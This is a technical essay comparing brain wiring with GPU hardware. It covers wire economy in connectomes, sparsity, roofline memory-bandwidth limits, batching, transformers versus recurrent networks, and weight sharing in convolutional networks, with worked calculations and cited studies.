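One way to test whether a brain's layout saves wire is to keep all the connections and move the neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, grouped into 11 clusters. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe an exhaustive search in which no other arrangement of the clusters needed less wire. Connectomes with thousands of neurons have too many arrangements to search, so Salova and Kovács (2025), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints*, compared the real arrangement with random ones. They shuffled the positions of neurons in pieces of fly, mouse and human brain, roughly a millimetre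 across. Shuffling made the total distance between connected neurons about twice as long in the fly sample, three times as long in the mouse and over six times as long in the human.

This shows that position matters, but a random arrangement is a weak comparison. The distances are also measured in straight lines between the centres of cells, whereas real axons follow indirect paths. The human sample's higher ratio may not mean that human wiring is more economical, because the sample records fewer than ten partners per neuron on average, while a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses.

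Salova and Kovács then found that distance alone could not explain which neurons connect. A model based only on distance reproduced the rapid fall in connections between distant neurons, but not the hubs, which are neurons with unusually many partners. The biggest hub in the mouse sample had 881 partners, about ten times as many as the model's biggest. A model that fixed only each neuron's number of partners reproduced the hubs, but its connections were 2.6 times too long on average in the mouse. Fixing both the number of partners and the total length of wire gave a much better match.

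Another test keeps the neurons where they are and changes which ones connect. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) applies this test to *C. elegans*, human brain scans and a small computer circuit. In one set of human scans, the average connection was less than half as long as in a randomly rewired network, but about twice as long as in a network rewired to save as much wire as possible. The circuit's connections were over six times as long as the minimum. The worm's were also far longer than the minimum, even though its clusters are in the best places for the connections it has.

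Why would evolution leave this saving on the table? Bassett and colleagues answer with Rent's rule, which an engineer noticed in computer circuits in the 1960s. Draw a boundary around a group of $n$ units in a circuit and count the connections $E$ that cross it. As the group gets larger,

$$E = k\,n^{p}$$

where $k$ is a constant. In a three-dimensional grid where units connect only to their neighbours, $p$ is 2/3, because the crossings grow with the surface of the group. In a flat grid it is 1/2. Dividing the human networks along their natural communities gave about 0.75 to 0.78, and the circuit 0.73. Both have more long-range connections than a grid has, and rewiring them to save wire brought the exponent down to below 0.6. Higher exponents go with more capable computer circuits, so Bassett and colleagues suggest that brains pay for the extra wire because it lets them do more. This is plausible,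 but they didn't measure what the brains could do. Researchers can put artificial networks under similar pressure by penalising long connections during training.

The simplest version of wire minimisation doesn't predict the shapes of individual branches. In the shortest set of lines joining several points, each branch splits in two, and the three lines that meet there lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules with three-dimensional reconstructions of human and fly neurons, blood vessels, trees, corals and a small flowering plant. In the human neurons, 79% of branch points split in two, but many split in three, which the rules forbid. Most branch points weren't flat, and the angles varied widely. Minimising the volume of branches modelled as simple cylinders allows more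 varied angles, but it doesn't explain the three-way splits either.

Minimising surface area explained the branching better than minimising length, though the two give the same result for thin branches. It predicts that two nearby two-way splits merge into a three-way one when a branch's circumference reaches about 0.83 of the distance between branch points. It also predicts that a thin enough side branch leaves a thick one at a right angle. Meng and colleagues found 4,003 of these right-angle sprouts in the human data, and 98% of them ended in a synapse. So a neuron may reach its neighbours with little material even though its branches break the rules for the shortest wire. Saving surface area makes sense for a neuron because a larger membrane takes more energy to keep charged. The evidence covers only small groups of branches, so it doesn't show that the layout of a whole brain minimises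 surface area.

### Three dimensions and a flat chip

Neurons can send axons in any direction, but a chip's wires run in a small number of layers on top of a flat sheet of transistors. Laughlin and Sejnowski give the example of a chip with seven layers, and note that wiring takes up to 90% of a chip, compared with 40 to 60% of a brain. They suggest that the brain's use of the third dimension may explain the difference, but they leave the question open.

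A third dimension makes room for more wires between the two halves of a system. The plane that halves a cube of $N$ units has an area of about $N^{2/3}$ units, while the line that halves a flat sheet of $N$ units is about $N^{1/2}$ units long. The cube's cut is larger by a factor of $N^{1/6}$, which *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) uses to argue that flat chips are badly suited to emulating a brain. The paper puts the factor at 660 for 86 billion neurons, but the sixth root of 86 billion is about 66. It then multiplies by 7,000, the number of targets per neuron, which exaggerates the traffic because a signal can cross the cut once and branch on the other side, as it does in an axon.

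The comparison also leaves out how much each wire carries. Laughlin and Sejnowski assume that an axon can carry at most 100 bits per second, which gives all the axons in the human cortex's white matter a combined capacity of around a terabit per second. One Rubin GPU's links to other GPUs carry 24 terabits (3 terabytes) per second at the revised speed. A chip has far fewer wires than a brain, but it can use the same wire for different connections billions of times a second, while an axon carries only the output of its own neuron. Newer hardware also uses some of the third dimension, for example by stacking memory chips in HBM.

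### Missing connections and silent neurons

A missing connection between two neurons uses none of the brain's resources. A neuron with 7,000 synapses can connect to at most one in every two million of the cortex's 16 billion neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* uses rounder numbers and gets one in a million. Nearby neurons are much more likely to be connected than distant ones. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the chance of a direct connection at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same column and one in a million for distant neurons. Written out as a table, the cortex's $W$ would have a relatively full band along the diagonal and be almost empty elsewhere.

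Silent neurons save energy too. Choosing which 5 of 100 neurons to activate gives 75 million possible patterns. About 26 neurons could produce nearly as many if each were free to be active or silent, but 13 of them would be active on average. The larger group needs fewer spikes but more cells, so which group uses less energy depends on how the energy for a spike compares with the energy for keeping a neuron at rest. Laughlin and Sejnowski collect estimates that put the most efficient share of active neurons between 1% and 16%. Synapses also save energy by often failing to release transmitter. These failures halve the energy that grey matter uses, and a neuron with 10,000 inputs may lose little information from them.

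Artificial networks also have many weights they don't need. Engineers prune them by setting the least useful weights to zero, often with little loss of accuracy. But zeros scattered at random save a GPU much less than missing axons save a brain.

The first difficulty is storage. In a full table, the position of a weight tells the GPU which units it joins. If software stores only the nonzero weights, it has to store their positions as well. A position in a row of 10,000 needs 14 bits, which programs usually round up to 16. With $b$ bits for a weight and $i$ for its position, the sparse version takes less memory only when the density, the fraction of nonzero weights, is below

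$$\frac{b}{b+i}$$

Sparse storage helps only when fewer than 50% of 16-bit weights, or fewer than 20% of 4-bit weights, are nonzero. Compressing the weights more tightly therefore raises the share that must be zero.

In the cortex, an axon physically connects a neuron to its targets, so no address has to be stored. If GPUs stored a network wired like the cortex, the addresses would take up most of the memory. Each 4-bit weight would need a 34-bit address to identify one of 16 billion neurons, so 150 trillion synapses would fill about 2,500 Rubin GPUs, compared with 260 for the weights alone. Shorter addresses for nearby neurons would reduce this number.

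A GPU also can't fetch weights one at a time, because it reads memory in blocks. These are typically at least 32 bytes, enough for 64 weights of 4 bits each. Suppose 400 of 10,000 senders are active, as in the cortical example, and the GPU stores $W$ row by row. A 32-byte block then covers 64 senders, and the chance that all of them are silent is $0.96^{64}$, or about 7%. The GPU has to fetch the other 93% of blocks even though it needs only 4% of the weights. *The Dimensionality Gap* puts the useful speed of scattered memory access at 1 to 10% of a GPU's peak.

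Storing $W$ by columns fixes this for a single input, because each sender's weights are then next to each other and the GPU can skip silent senders. It works less well for a batch, because different senders are silent for different inputs. In a batch of 100 unrelated inputs, the chance that a sender is silent for all of them is under 2%, so the GPU fetches nearly every column. Event-driven chips avoid some of this fetching because they don't process inputs the way a GPU does, and do work only when a unit fires.

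Finally, sparse code may leave the GPU's fastest circuits, the tensor cores, idle, because they multiply dense blocks and scattered weights don't fill them. Rubin's general-purpose circuits can do the work instead, but NVIDIA lists them at 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second, against 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations on the tensor cores. If arithmetic limits speed, sparse code on the slower circuits is faster than dense code on the tensor cores only when about 3% or less of the weights are nonzero. If the dense code uses 4-bit arithmetic, that share has to be below 0.4%.

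The break-even density depends on what limits the GPU's speed. For a single input, when fetching weights takes most of the time, sparse code can be faster at densities of up to 20 to 50%. For a large batch, the threshold may be a few percent or less. These thresholds are calculated from peak speeds, and good software can shift them by packing scattered weights into denser blocks. Even the lowest threshold is thousands of times higher than the connection density of the human cortex.

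### Zeros that a GPU can skip

GPUs gain more from zeros that come in a regular pattern. In the 2:4 pattern, which NVIDIA's GPUs have supported since 2020, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores two weights from each group, plus two bits per stored weight to record its position. The tensor core uses those bits to pick the two matching activations and skips the other two. This doubles the peak speed and reduces the storage for four 16-bit weights from 64 bits to 36.

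A network benefits only if its weights fit the pattern. If half its weights are zero in random places, 5 groups in 16 still have too many nonzero weights. Engineers then have to remove some useful weights and usually retrain the network to recover its accuracy. A network with 98% zeros runs no faster in this mode than one with 50%.

Mixture-of-experts models skip much larger blocks. They replace some of a network's large layers with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a word or piece of a word, a small router selects a few experts and skips the rest. If it selects 8 of 256 experts, the token uses about 3% of the expert weights, similar to the share of cortical neurons that fire in ten milliseconds. Each expert's matrices are dense, so the tensor cores can run at full speed.

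These savings require more communication between GPUs, because large models spread their experts over many of them. Each token's activations have to be sent to the chosen experts and the results sent back. Since tokens on every GPU may need experts on any other, the traffic is all-to-all. NVIDIA describes mixture-of-experts models as "dominated by dynamic all-to-all communication" and designed its 72-GPU rack partly to handle it.

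As a rough calculation, suppose each token has 8,000 activations of one byte, and each expert has three matrices of 8,000 by 2,000 weights. Running a token through eight experts takes 768 million operations, or 22 nanoseconds at Rubin's peak 4-bit speed. If all eight are on other GPUs, the token's GPU sends out 64 kilobytes and gets 64 back. When every GPU is both sending its own tokens and returning results for others, its outgoing link carries 128 kilobytes per token, which takes about 85 nanoseconds at the revised 1.5 terabytes per second. Software can hide some of the delay by doing other work during the transfer, and can send one copy to a GPU that holds several of the chosen experts. The model still saves a great deal of arithmetic, but distance is again a major constraint, much as it is in a brain.

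### Fewer units that send

A network can also reduce communication by sending fewer activations. Biological neurons may do this with their dendrites. Each branch of a dendrite can respond nonlinearly to its own inputs, almost like a small neuron, but all the branches share a single axon.

*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* tests this arrangement in artificial networks. An ordinary layer with $D$ inputs and $D$ units has $D^2$ weights. In the dendritic version, each unit has $K$ branches. A branch adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function, then the unit adds up the branches and sends out one number. A layer of $D'$ such units has $K D'^2$ weights, so the two layers have equally many when

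$$D' = \frac{D}{\sqrt{K}}$$

For example, 8 ordinary units and 4 units with four branches each both have 64 weights.

The main experiment used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, and the ImageNet collection of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Versions with 4, 16 and 64 branches per unit had a half, a quarter and an eighth as many units as the original, respectively, and about the same number of weights. Accuracy stayed about the same down to a quarter of the units, with or without pruning 85% of the weights.

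Earlier studies reported that dendrites let a network learn more from the same number of weights. The new results suggest that much of this advantage came from the sparse connections in their models, and that the nonlinear branches mainly reduce communication. But ResNet-18 is small and old by current standards, and the study doesn't fully explain why so many branches can share an output without losing accuracy.

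In tissue, fewer units would mean fewer axons, though each would have to reach more synapses. The length of the shortest branching wire through $n$ random points in a fixed volume grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$, so doubling the number of targets takes less than double the wire. With 16 branches per neuron, there are a quarter as many axons, each with four times as many targets, and total axon length falls by about 37%. The calculation leaves out the wiring of the dendrites, which would change little, according to the study.

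On a GPU, giving each unit 16 branches means that each layer sends a quarter as many activations to the next. This reduces memory traffic when a large batch produces many activations, and it may also reduce traffic between chips if a layer's units are spread over several. But the number of weights stays the same, so the GPU still has to fetch just as many from memory.

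## Memory bandwidth and the need to use each weight many times

Batching saves time as well as energy. Rubin takes 2.6 microseconds to fetch a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix but only 6 nanoseconds to apply it to one input, so its arithmetic circuits stay busy only if each fetch serves many inputs. The number of inputs required depends mostly on the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

### The roofline

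Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it moves between memory and the processor. Suppose a calculation needs $F$ operations and moves $Q$ bytes, on a chip with peak arithmetic speed $P$ and memory bandwidth $\beta$. The arithmetic takes at least $F/P$ seconds and the transfer at least $Q/\beta$. A GPU can fetch the next block of weights while it multiplies by the current one, so the best possible time is the longer of the two. Writing $I = F/Q$ for the arithmetic intensity,

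$$\text{attainable speed} = \frac{F}{\max(F/P,\ Q/\beta)} = \min(P,\ \beta I)$$

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) proposed this rule to help programmers find what was slowing their code. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. Memory bandwidth limits the speed to the left of the corner, which is at $P/\beta$, and arithmetic limits it to the right. Intensity is calculated using only the bytes that travel to or from main memory, so a program can raise its intensity by making better use of the chip's cache.

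For an ordinary two-core processor of the time, Williams and colleagues put the corner at about 1 operation per byte. Its four-core successor did arithmetic four times as fast with the same memory bandwidth, which moved the corner to 4.4. For Rubin it is at

$$\frac{35\times10^{15}\ \text{operations/s}}{19.2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}} \approx 1{,}820\ \text{operations per byte}$$

A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, and each token needs one multiplication and one addition with it. That is 4 operations per byte per token, so Rubin must use each fetched weight for about 455 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. This is also the ratio between the 2.6 microseconds and the 6 nanoseconds.

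With the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA first announced, 400 tokens would have been enough. PCWPlus reported that the cut in bandwidth did not change the chip's computing performance, so the chip must now use each weight about 15% more times to reach the same peak.

| Chip and number format | Operations per byte at the corner | Tokens needed per fetched weight |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | about 300 | about 300 |
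| Blackwell, 4-bit | 1,250 | about 310 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1,820 | about 455 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 910 | about 455 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 210 | about 210 |

Using numbers with fewer bits doesn't necessarily reduce how many times a chip must reuse each weight. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the bytes in each weight but also doubles Rubin's arithmetic speed, so the required reuse stays the same. Rubin needs less reuse at 16 bits because its 16-bit arithmetic is much slower. Software can also store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 16, which lowers the threshold to about 52 tokens. The arithmetic units are then easier to keep busy, but they run at about a ninth of the chip's best speed.

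These thresholds leave out the activations, which also have to travel. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, part of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, gives the full formula for 16-bit numbers. With $B$ tokens, $D$ inputs and $F$ outputs (no longer the $F$ above), the intensity is

$$I = \frac{BDF}{BD + DF + BF}$$

This is close to $B$ when the batch is much smaller than the matrix. For Rubin and the 10,000-by-10,000 matrix, reading 4-bit inputs and writing 16-bit outputs would add 25 kilobytes of memory traffic per token and raise the threshold from 455 tokens to about 590.

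Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes one token in 32 on average, so a batch must contain about 14,600 tokens for each expert to process an average of 455.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model has all of a prompt's tokens from the start, so each layer can process them together. Tokens from the same text count towards the batch just as tokens from different texts do, so a prompt of a few thousand tokens is well past Rubin's threshold on its own.

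Writing is different because each new token depends on the one before it. For every token, the GPU rereads all the model's weights from HBM, along with the key-value cache, which stores activations from earlier tokens (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the arithmetic intensity of writing a single text at one to two operations per byte.

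Consider a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights, all of which it uses for every token. The weights take up 50 gigabytes, so Rubin needs at least 2.6 milliseconds to fetch them, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 6 microseconds. At these peak speeds, reading a 16,000-token prompt would take 0.09 seconds and writing 16,000 tokens would take 42 seconds. (Both figures leave out attention, the step in which tokens draw on earlier ones.)

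Companies that run these models therefore write many answers at once:

| Texts written at once | Time per token in each text | Tokens per second, all texts | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 milliseconds | 380 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 2.6 milliseconds | 12,000 | 7% |
| 455 | 2.6 milliseconds | 175,000 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11 milliseconds | 175,000 | 100% |

Up to 455 texts, each additional one is almost free. After that, adding texts makes all of them slower without raising the total output.

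Real systems gain less than this from batching because every text has its own key-value cache. How To Scale Your Model analyzes the general case, where each input in a batch comes with a separate matrix of 8-bit numbers. The intensity is about 2 whatever the batch size, because each additional input increases the data to fetch and the arithmetic in the same proportion. With long texts, reading the caches can take longer than reading the weights.

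A small batch may also give a user a faster answer. Adiletta and colleagues argue that models which write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer need small batches, sometimes of a single text. Speculative decoding can speed up a small batch. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses with one fetch of its weights. The checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps much less when the batch is large.

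Training is more like reading than writing because the text already exists. The model can predict the next token at every position at once, as long as no position has access to later tokens. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a batch of 512 texts, each 4,096 tokens long, on 128 GPUs. Each GPU gets about 16,000 tokens, which is 36 times Rubin's threshold.

### How close real GPUs come to the limit

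Adiletta and colleagues measured the power used by four H100s running a version of Llama with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The model handled 32 texts at a time, each with a 16,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer. The GPUs used 90% of their rated power while reading the prompts and 34% while writing the answers. The chips also get much less done while writing, so each operation takes far more energy than it does in a large batch.

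A batch of 32 is far below the H100's threshold of about 300, so the roofline model correctly predicts that the chip's arithmetic units will be mostly idle. The model also implies that the chip could use its full memory bandwidth, but the H100s used only 32% of it while generating text.

Part of the problem is that the matrices are too small. When Adiletta and colleagues tested single matrix products, the H100 reached full bandwidth only with more than about a gigabyte of data, and the 4-bit version of the 10,000-by-10,000 matrix is only 50 megabytes. Each product is delayed while its kernel starts and the first data arrive, and this delay takes up more of the total time when the matrix is small. Splitting a model over more GPUs or compressing its weights makes the pieces even smaller. The times for Rubin above are therefore best cases.

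Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that GPUs with faster memory used a smaller share of their peak bandwidth when generating one text at a time. Chen ran three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs. With one of the models and a short context, the slowest GPU, the L4, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100's memory is 11 times as fast as the L4's, but the H100 generated text less than four times as fast.

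Chen suspected that the GPU was waiting for the CPU that launches its kernels. To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence of launches once and had the GPU replay it. Writing became 26% faster on the H100 and only 3% faster on the L4. This supports the idea that launches matter more on faster chips, but not Chen's stronger claim that they account for the H100's whole shortfall. A 26% gain would take the H100 from 27% of its peak bandwidth to about 34%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

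Storing weights in fewer bytes doesn't always speed up a model as much as it should. Using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones should cut the time per token by about 75%. Chen tested three ways of doing this on the L4, and they cut the time by 5%, 27% and 72%, depending on how well the software handled compressed weights.

Larger batches can also fall short of the roofline. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares an H100 with an L40S, a GPU with less than half its bandwidth, on batches of 32 using 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 should be faster according to the roofline, but the L40S was faster in the measurements because the matrix products were too small to keep all of the H100's processors busy.

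The roofline is a reliable upper limit on performance, but actual performance often falls well below it. It still explains why small batches leave arithmetic units idle, though the measurements suggest that generating one token at a time reduces performance more than the formula implies.

### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Until about 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a list of activations, called the hidden state, that has to summarise everything so far. In a simple version, the state after token $t$ is

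$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

where $x_t$ represents the token, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. During training, a GPU can calculate $U x_t$ for all the tokens at once. It can't do the same with $W$, because $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$, which depends on $h_{t-3}$, and so on back to the start. A text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 steps, and unless $W$ is small enough to stay in the chip's SRAM, the GPU has to fetch it again at every step. Only tokens from different texts can share a fetch.

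A transformer layer can process all the tokens in a text at once, because it takes its information about earlier tokens from the layer below, which has already processed every position. The GPU still has to finish one layer before it starts the next, but a large model has only perhaps a hundred layers, and the GPU uses each layer's weights for all the tokens in the batch.

In the training example with 128 GPUs, each GPU holds four texts. A transformer uses each fetched weight for about 16,000 tokens, while a recurrent network uses it for four tokens, which is less than 1% of Rubin's threshold.

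Larger batches would help the recurrent network, but giving every GPU 455 texts would mean processing 240 million tokens before each weight update, instead of 2 million. Past a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the update, so most of the extra computation would be wasted.

The GPUs could instead split one copy of the network among them, so that all 512 texts share each fetch. For a network with 100 billion weights, the arithmetic for one step would then take about 23 microseconds at peak speed. Adiletta and colleagues report that launching a kernel and exchanging results between chips can take tens of microseconds for a single layer, so the GPUs would still spend most of their time waiting.

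The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 gave faster parallel training as a main reason for dropping recurrence. Parallel training can't fully explain the transformer's success, because convolutional networks can also process every position of a known text at once, and transformers overtook them too. Attention gives each token direct access to every earlier one, whereas a recurrent network has to fit the past into a state of fixed size, and its training signal tends to fade over many steps. Parallel training probably made it practical to train transformers on so much text, while attention helped them learn more from it.

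Newer recurrent networks get parallel training back by removing the nonlinear function between steps. In the simplest case, each number in the state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the layer's input at position $t$. Two steps in a row give

$$h_2 = a_2 a_1 h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

This has the same form as a single step, with $a_2 a_1$ in place of $a$ and $a_2 b_1 + b_2$ in place of $b$. A GPU can therefore combine neighbouring steps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, finishing 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. It needs the large matrices only to calculate $a_t$, $b_t$ and the layer's output, which it can do for all the tokens together.

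Mamba (2023) is the best-known design of this kind. Its successor, Mamba-2, rearranges much of the work into matrix products to make better use of tensor cores. These networks are still nonlinear from one layer to the next, but within a layer the state can change from token to token only in a restricted way. This may make some tasks harder, such as tracking several objects through a long series of swaps.

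The advantage applies to training and to processing prompts. When one of these networks generates text, it has to produce one token at a time, and the GPU fetches all the network's weights for each token, as it does for a transformer. Unlike a transformer, the network has a fixed-size state, so it doesn't need a key-value cache that grows with the text.

### A single stream with nothing to fetch

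A brain handles one stream of experience and has to respond while the stream is still arriving. Beren, a machine-learning researcher with a background in neuroscience, describes this in a blog post as learning with a batch size of one, and points out that neurons have no natural batch dimension. A GPU can keep a separate running total for every input in a batch, but if two unrelated inputs reached a neuron at the same moment, it would respond to the sum of their currents.

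The brain can't process a batch of inputs through the same synapses at once, because each synapse is a physical object in one place and can carry only one signal at a time. Beren attributes this limit partly to the brain's two-dimensional layout, which leaves no spare dimension for a batch. But the layout is a less basic reason, since currents from different inputs would mix just as much in a solid block of neurons.

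A batch of one wastes the most memory bandwidth on a GPU but none in a brain, where the weights are already in the synapses. Storing weights in the synapses also removes the main hardware objection to recurrence, because applying the same $W$ 4,096 times in a row takes 4,096 fetches on a GPU and none in a brain. Beren notes that brains use recurrence to handle time, while transformers treat time as one more dimension of the data.

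The memory bandwidth a GPU needs depends on how many times it uses each weight per fetch. A synapse also reuses its weight, for one input after another, as long as it lasts. Yu and colleagues estimate a rate of 1.2 spikes per second for the awake human cortex, at which a synapse receives about 38 million spikes a year. A GPU generating a single text at 380 tokens per second uses each weight that many times in little more than a day, but it is still inefficient because it fetches the weight again for every use.

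Each weight in a brain has its own machinery, so the brain doesn't have to fetch weights, but most of that machinery is idle at any moment. A GPU has far fewer arithmetic circuits than weights, so it has to load the weights into those circuits in turn. Batching keeps the circuits busy by using each loaded weight for many inputs, but it doesn't speed up the processing of a single input.

Rubin holds 288 gigabytes and reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading its whole memory takes 15 milliseconds. If a network fills that memory and every step needs all the weights, it can run at most 67 steps per second. Synapses respond in around ten milliseconds, so the GPU's enormous speed advantage on a single matrix disappears when it has to use everything in its memory. Adiletta and colleagues make the general point that when a model fills the memory, the ratio of bandwidth to capacity sets the shortest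 possible time per token. Getting that time down to a millisecond would take about 15 times Rubin's ratio.

If we ignore activations and the links between chips, the roughly 260 Rubins needed to store the cortex's weights could run either one copy of the network or about 455 copies, each at up to 67 steps per second, but the ability to run more copies doesn't help someone who needs only one.

Part of this contrast comes from the task rather than the hardware. If a brain collected 455 moments of ten milliseconds each to process them together, it would have to wait over four and a half seconds, far too long to catch a ball. A GPU that controls a robot has the same problem. Chen points out that a robot often has a single stream of input and needs the next output immediately, so the GPU has no batch of inputs to share each weight it fetches. A data centre could combine the streams of many robots,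 but each robot would then have to wait for signals to travel to the data centre and back.

The constraint is weaker when a GPU learns from recordings. A single text of 4,096 tokens gives Rubin nine times the weight reuse it needs, so one GPU could train a transformer on one text at a time without wasting much of its arithmetic capacity. Averaging over hundreds of unrelated experiences in each batch makes learning less noisy and lets more GPUs share the work, but it isn't necessary for using the chip efficiently. The GPU does need a long enough stretch of the stream to be available before it starts work.

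One way to avoid the bandwidth problem is to put memory and arithmetic in the same place, as a brain does. Beren also suggests keeping them separate and designing networks that do more calculation with each weight, even for a single input.

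## Using the same weights in many places at once

Weight sharing does more calculation with each weight by applying it at many positions of a single input. Most of the networks that run well on GPUs rely on it. Copying a network similarly lets several machines use the same weights. Both methods need one weight to act in several places. This is possible on a GPU because the weight is a stored number that can be sent to any number of arithmetic circuits. A synapse's weight can't be shared this way because it is a physical property of the junction between two particular cells.

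### One filter for a whole image

Convolutional networks were the standard design for image recognition before transformers. Each unit receives input from a small patch of the image and applies a filter, a small table of weights that detects one feature, such as a vertical edge. An edge looks much the same wherever it appears, so the network uses the same filter everywhere. For a row of pixels with values $x_j$, the output at position $i$ is

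$$z_i = \sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j$$

where $w_{i-j}$ is zero unless $i$ and $j$ are within half a filter's width of each other. The weight depends only on how far apart $i$ and $j$ are and in which direction, so it stays the same if both move along by one pixel. A locally connected network has the same small patches, but each position has its own weights:

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

With filters three pixels wide, the convolutional layer's table $W$ contains only three different numbers, which repeat along its diagonals. The locally connected layer's table has three new numbers in every row.

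The saving is much larger in two dimensions. Take a layer with 56 × 56 positions, 64 numbers (called channels) coming in at each position and 64 going out, and filters that cover 3 × 3 positions. If all positions share their weights, the layer has

$$3 \times 3 \times 64 \times 64 = 36{,}864$$

of them. If each of the 3,136 positions has its own, the layer has about 116 million.

| One layer, one image | Shared weights | Separate weights |
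|---|---|---|
| Different weights | 36,864 | 116 million |
| Memory at 4 bits per weight | 18 kilobytes | 58 megabytes |
| Multiplications | 116 million | 116 million |
| Times the GPU uses each weight | 3,136 | 1 |
| Shortest time on a Rubin | 0.03 microseconds | 3 microseconds |
| Synapses needed in tissue | 116 million | 116 million |

These figures ignore the edges of the image, where filters have fewer inputs. Both versions do the same arithmetic, but the shared one uses each weight nearly seven times as often as is needed to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy. The shared version spends most of its 0.03 microseconds moving activations, which take up far more memory than its weights. The version with separate weights would need a batch of 455 images to use the chip as efficiently.

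Sharing weights would save nothing in a brain, because neurons at every position need their own synapses even if their weights are equal. Equal weights could help a brain only by improving learning.

Transformers also apply the same weights to every token of a text. Image transformers cut the picture into patches and apply the same weights to each patch. A recurrent network reuses its weights over time instead of across positions, and a brain can do that too.

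### Visiting positions in turn

Cannell argues that the visual cortex resembles a convolutional network without the compression that comes from reusing one set of weights. A fast chip can hold one small network and run it over the patches of an image one after another. Neurons are slow, and an animal has to react within a fraction of a second, so the brain must process all the patches at the same time, with a separate circuit for each.

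If one patch of tissue took ten milliseconds for each position in the example layer, it would need 31 seconds to cover all 3,136 positions for a single image. A GPU both copies the weights and reuses each copy. Each of Rubin's 224 multiprocessors can load its own copy of the 18-kilobyte filters and apply them to 14 positions. The copies don't drift apart because they exist only while the kernel runs.

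Cannell's argument explains why a brain needs many parallel circuits, but those circuits could still have equal weights if something kept them equal. Learning makes this difficult. Suppose a synapse gets stronger because of something on the left of the visual field. Its 3,135 counterparts would have to change by the same amount, and as *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) points out, nobody knows of a mechanism that could carry weights between distant synapses. (Backpropagation runs into a related problem, weight transport, when it sends errors backwards.)

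### What sharing does for learning

How much does a network lose by learning each position separately? Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, worked out the answer for a simplified case. A fixed convolutional network, the teacher, labels random inputs that each have $P$ positions. Two student networks learn to reproduce the labels, one with shared filters and one with a separate filter for each position. If the positions are statistically independent, the two students' errors are related by

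$$\varepsilon_{\text{separate}}(P\,t) = \varepsilon_{\text{shared}}(t)$$

where $t$ is the number of training examples. The students go through exactly the same stages, but the one with separate filters needs $P$ times as many examples. This is because each example teaches a shared filter something at every position, while a separate filter learns only from its own.

Neighbouring patches in real images tend to look alike, so positions aren't independent. In the model, correlation between positions can shrink the advantage of sharing or even reverse it. A mistake in a shared filter recurs at every position, and the errors add up when the inputs are correlated, whereas mistakes in separate filters are independent and partly cancel. With noisy labels, six positions and a correlation of 0.5, Mori and Weber's formula gives the student with shared filters about three times the final error of the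 student with separate filters, if both learn at the same small rate. When each student has the best learning rate for the length of its training, separate filters do better in short training with strong correlations, and shared filters do better in longer training.

These results come from Gaussian inputs in which every pair of positions is equally correlated, but in a photograph the correlation falls with distance. The teacher is also exactly convolutional, which favours sharing. So although the factor of $P$ is a guide to how sharing helps, we shouldn't expect the example layer to learn 3,136 times faster on real images.

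Some of the benefit of convolution comes from its small patches and doesn't require sharing weights. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) analyses a simplified network and finds that small patches limit overfitting even when each position has its own weights. Cortex also has small patches, so it can get this part of the benefit.

### Experiments without shared weights

In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse networks perform on real images without weight sharing. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and a half-width ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Each network had a convolutional version and a locally connected one. The networks are small by current standards, but few later experiments isolate the effect of sharing as cleanly.

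They then tried two ways of making the separate filters more alike. The first was to show the network several shifted copies of each image, much as eye movements shift an image across the retina. The second was to interrupt training with a sleep-like phase that evened out the weights.

| Network | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 88.3% | 63.5% |
| Separate weights | 80.9% | 46.7% |
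| Separate, 4 shifted copies of each image | 82.9% | not tested |
| Separate, 16 shifted copies of each image | 85.0% | not tested |
| Separate, evened out after every batch | 87.4% | 61.7% |
| Separate, evened out every 10 batches | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Separate, evened out every 100 batches | 82.0% | 54.5% |

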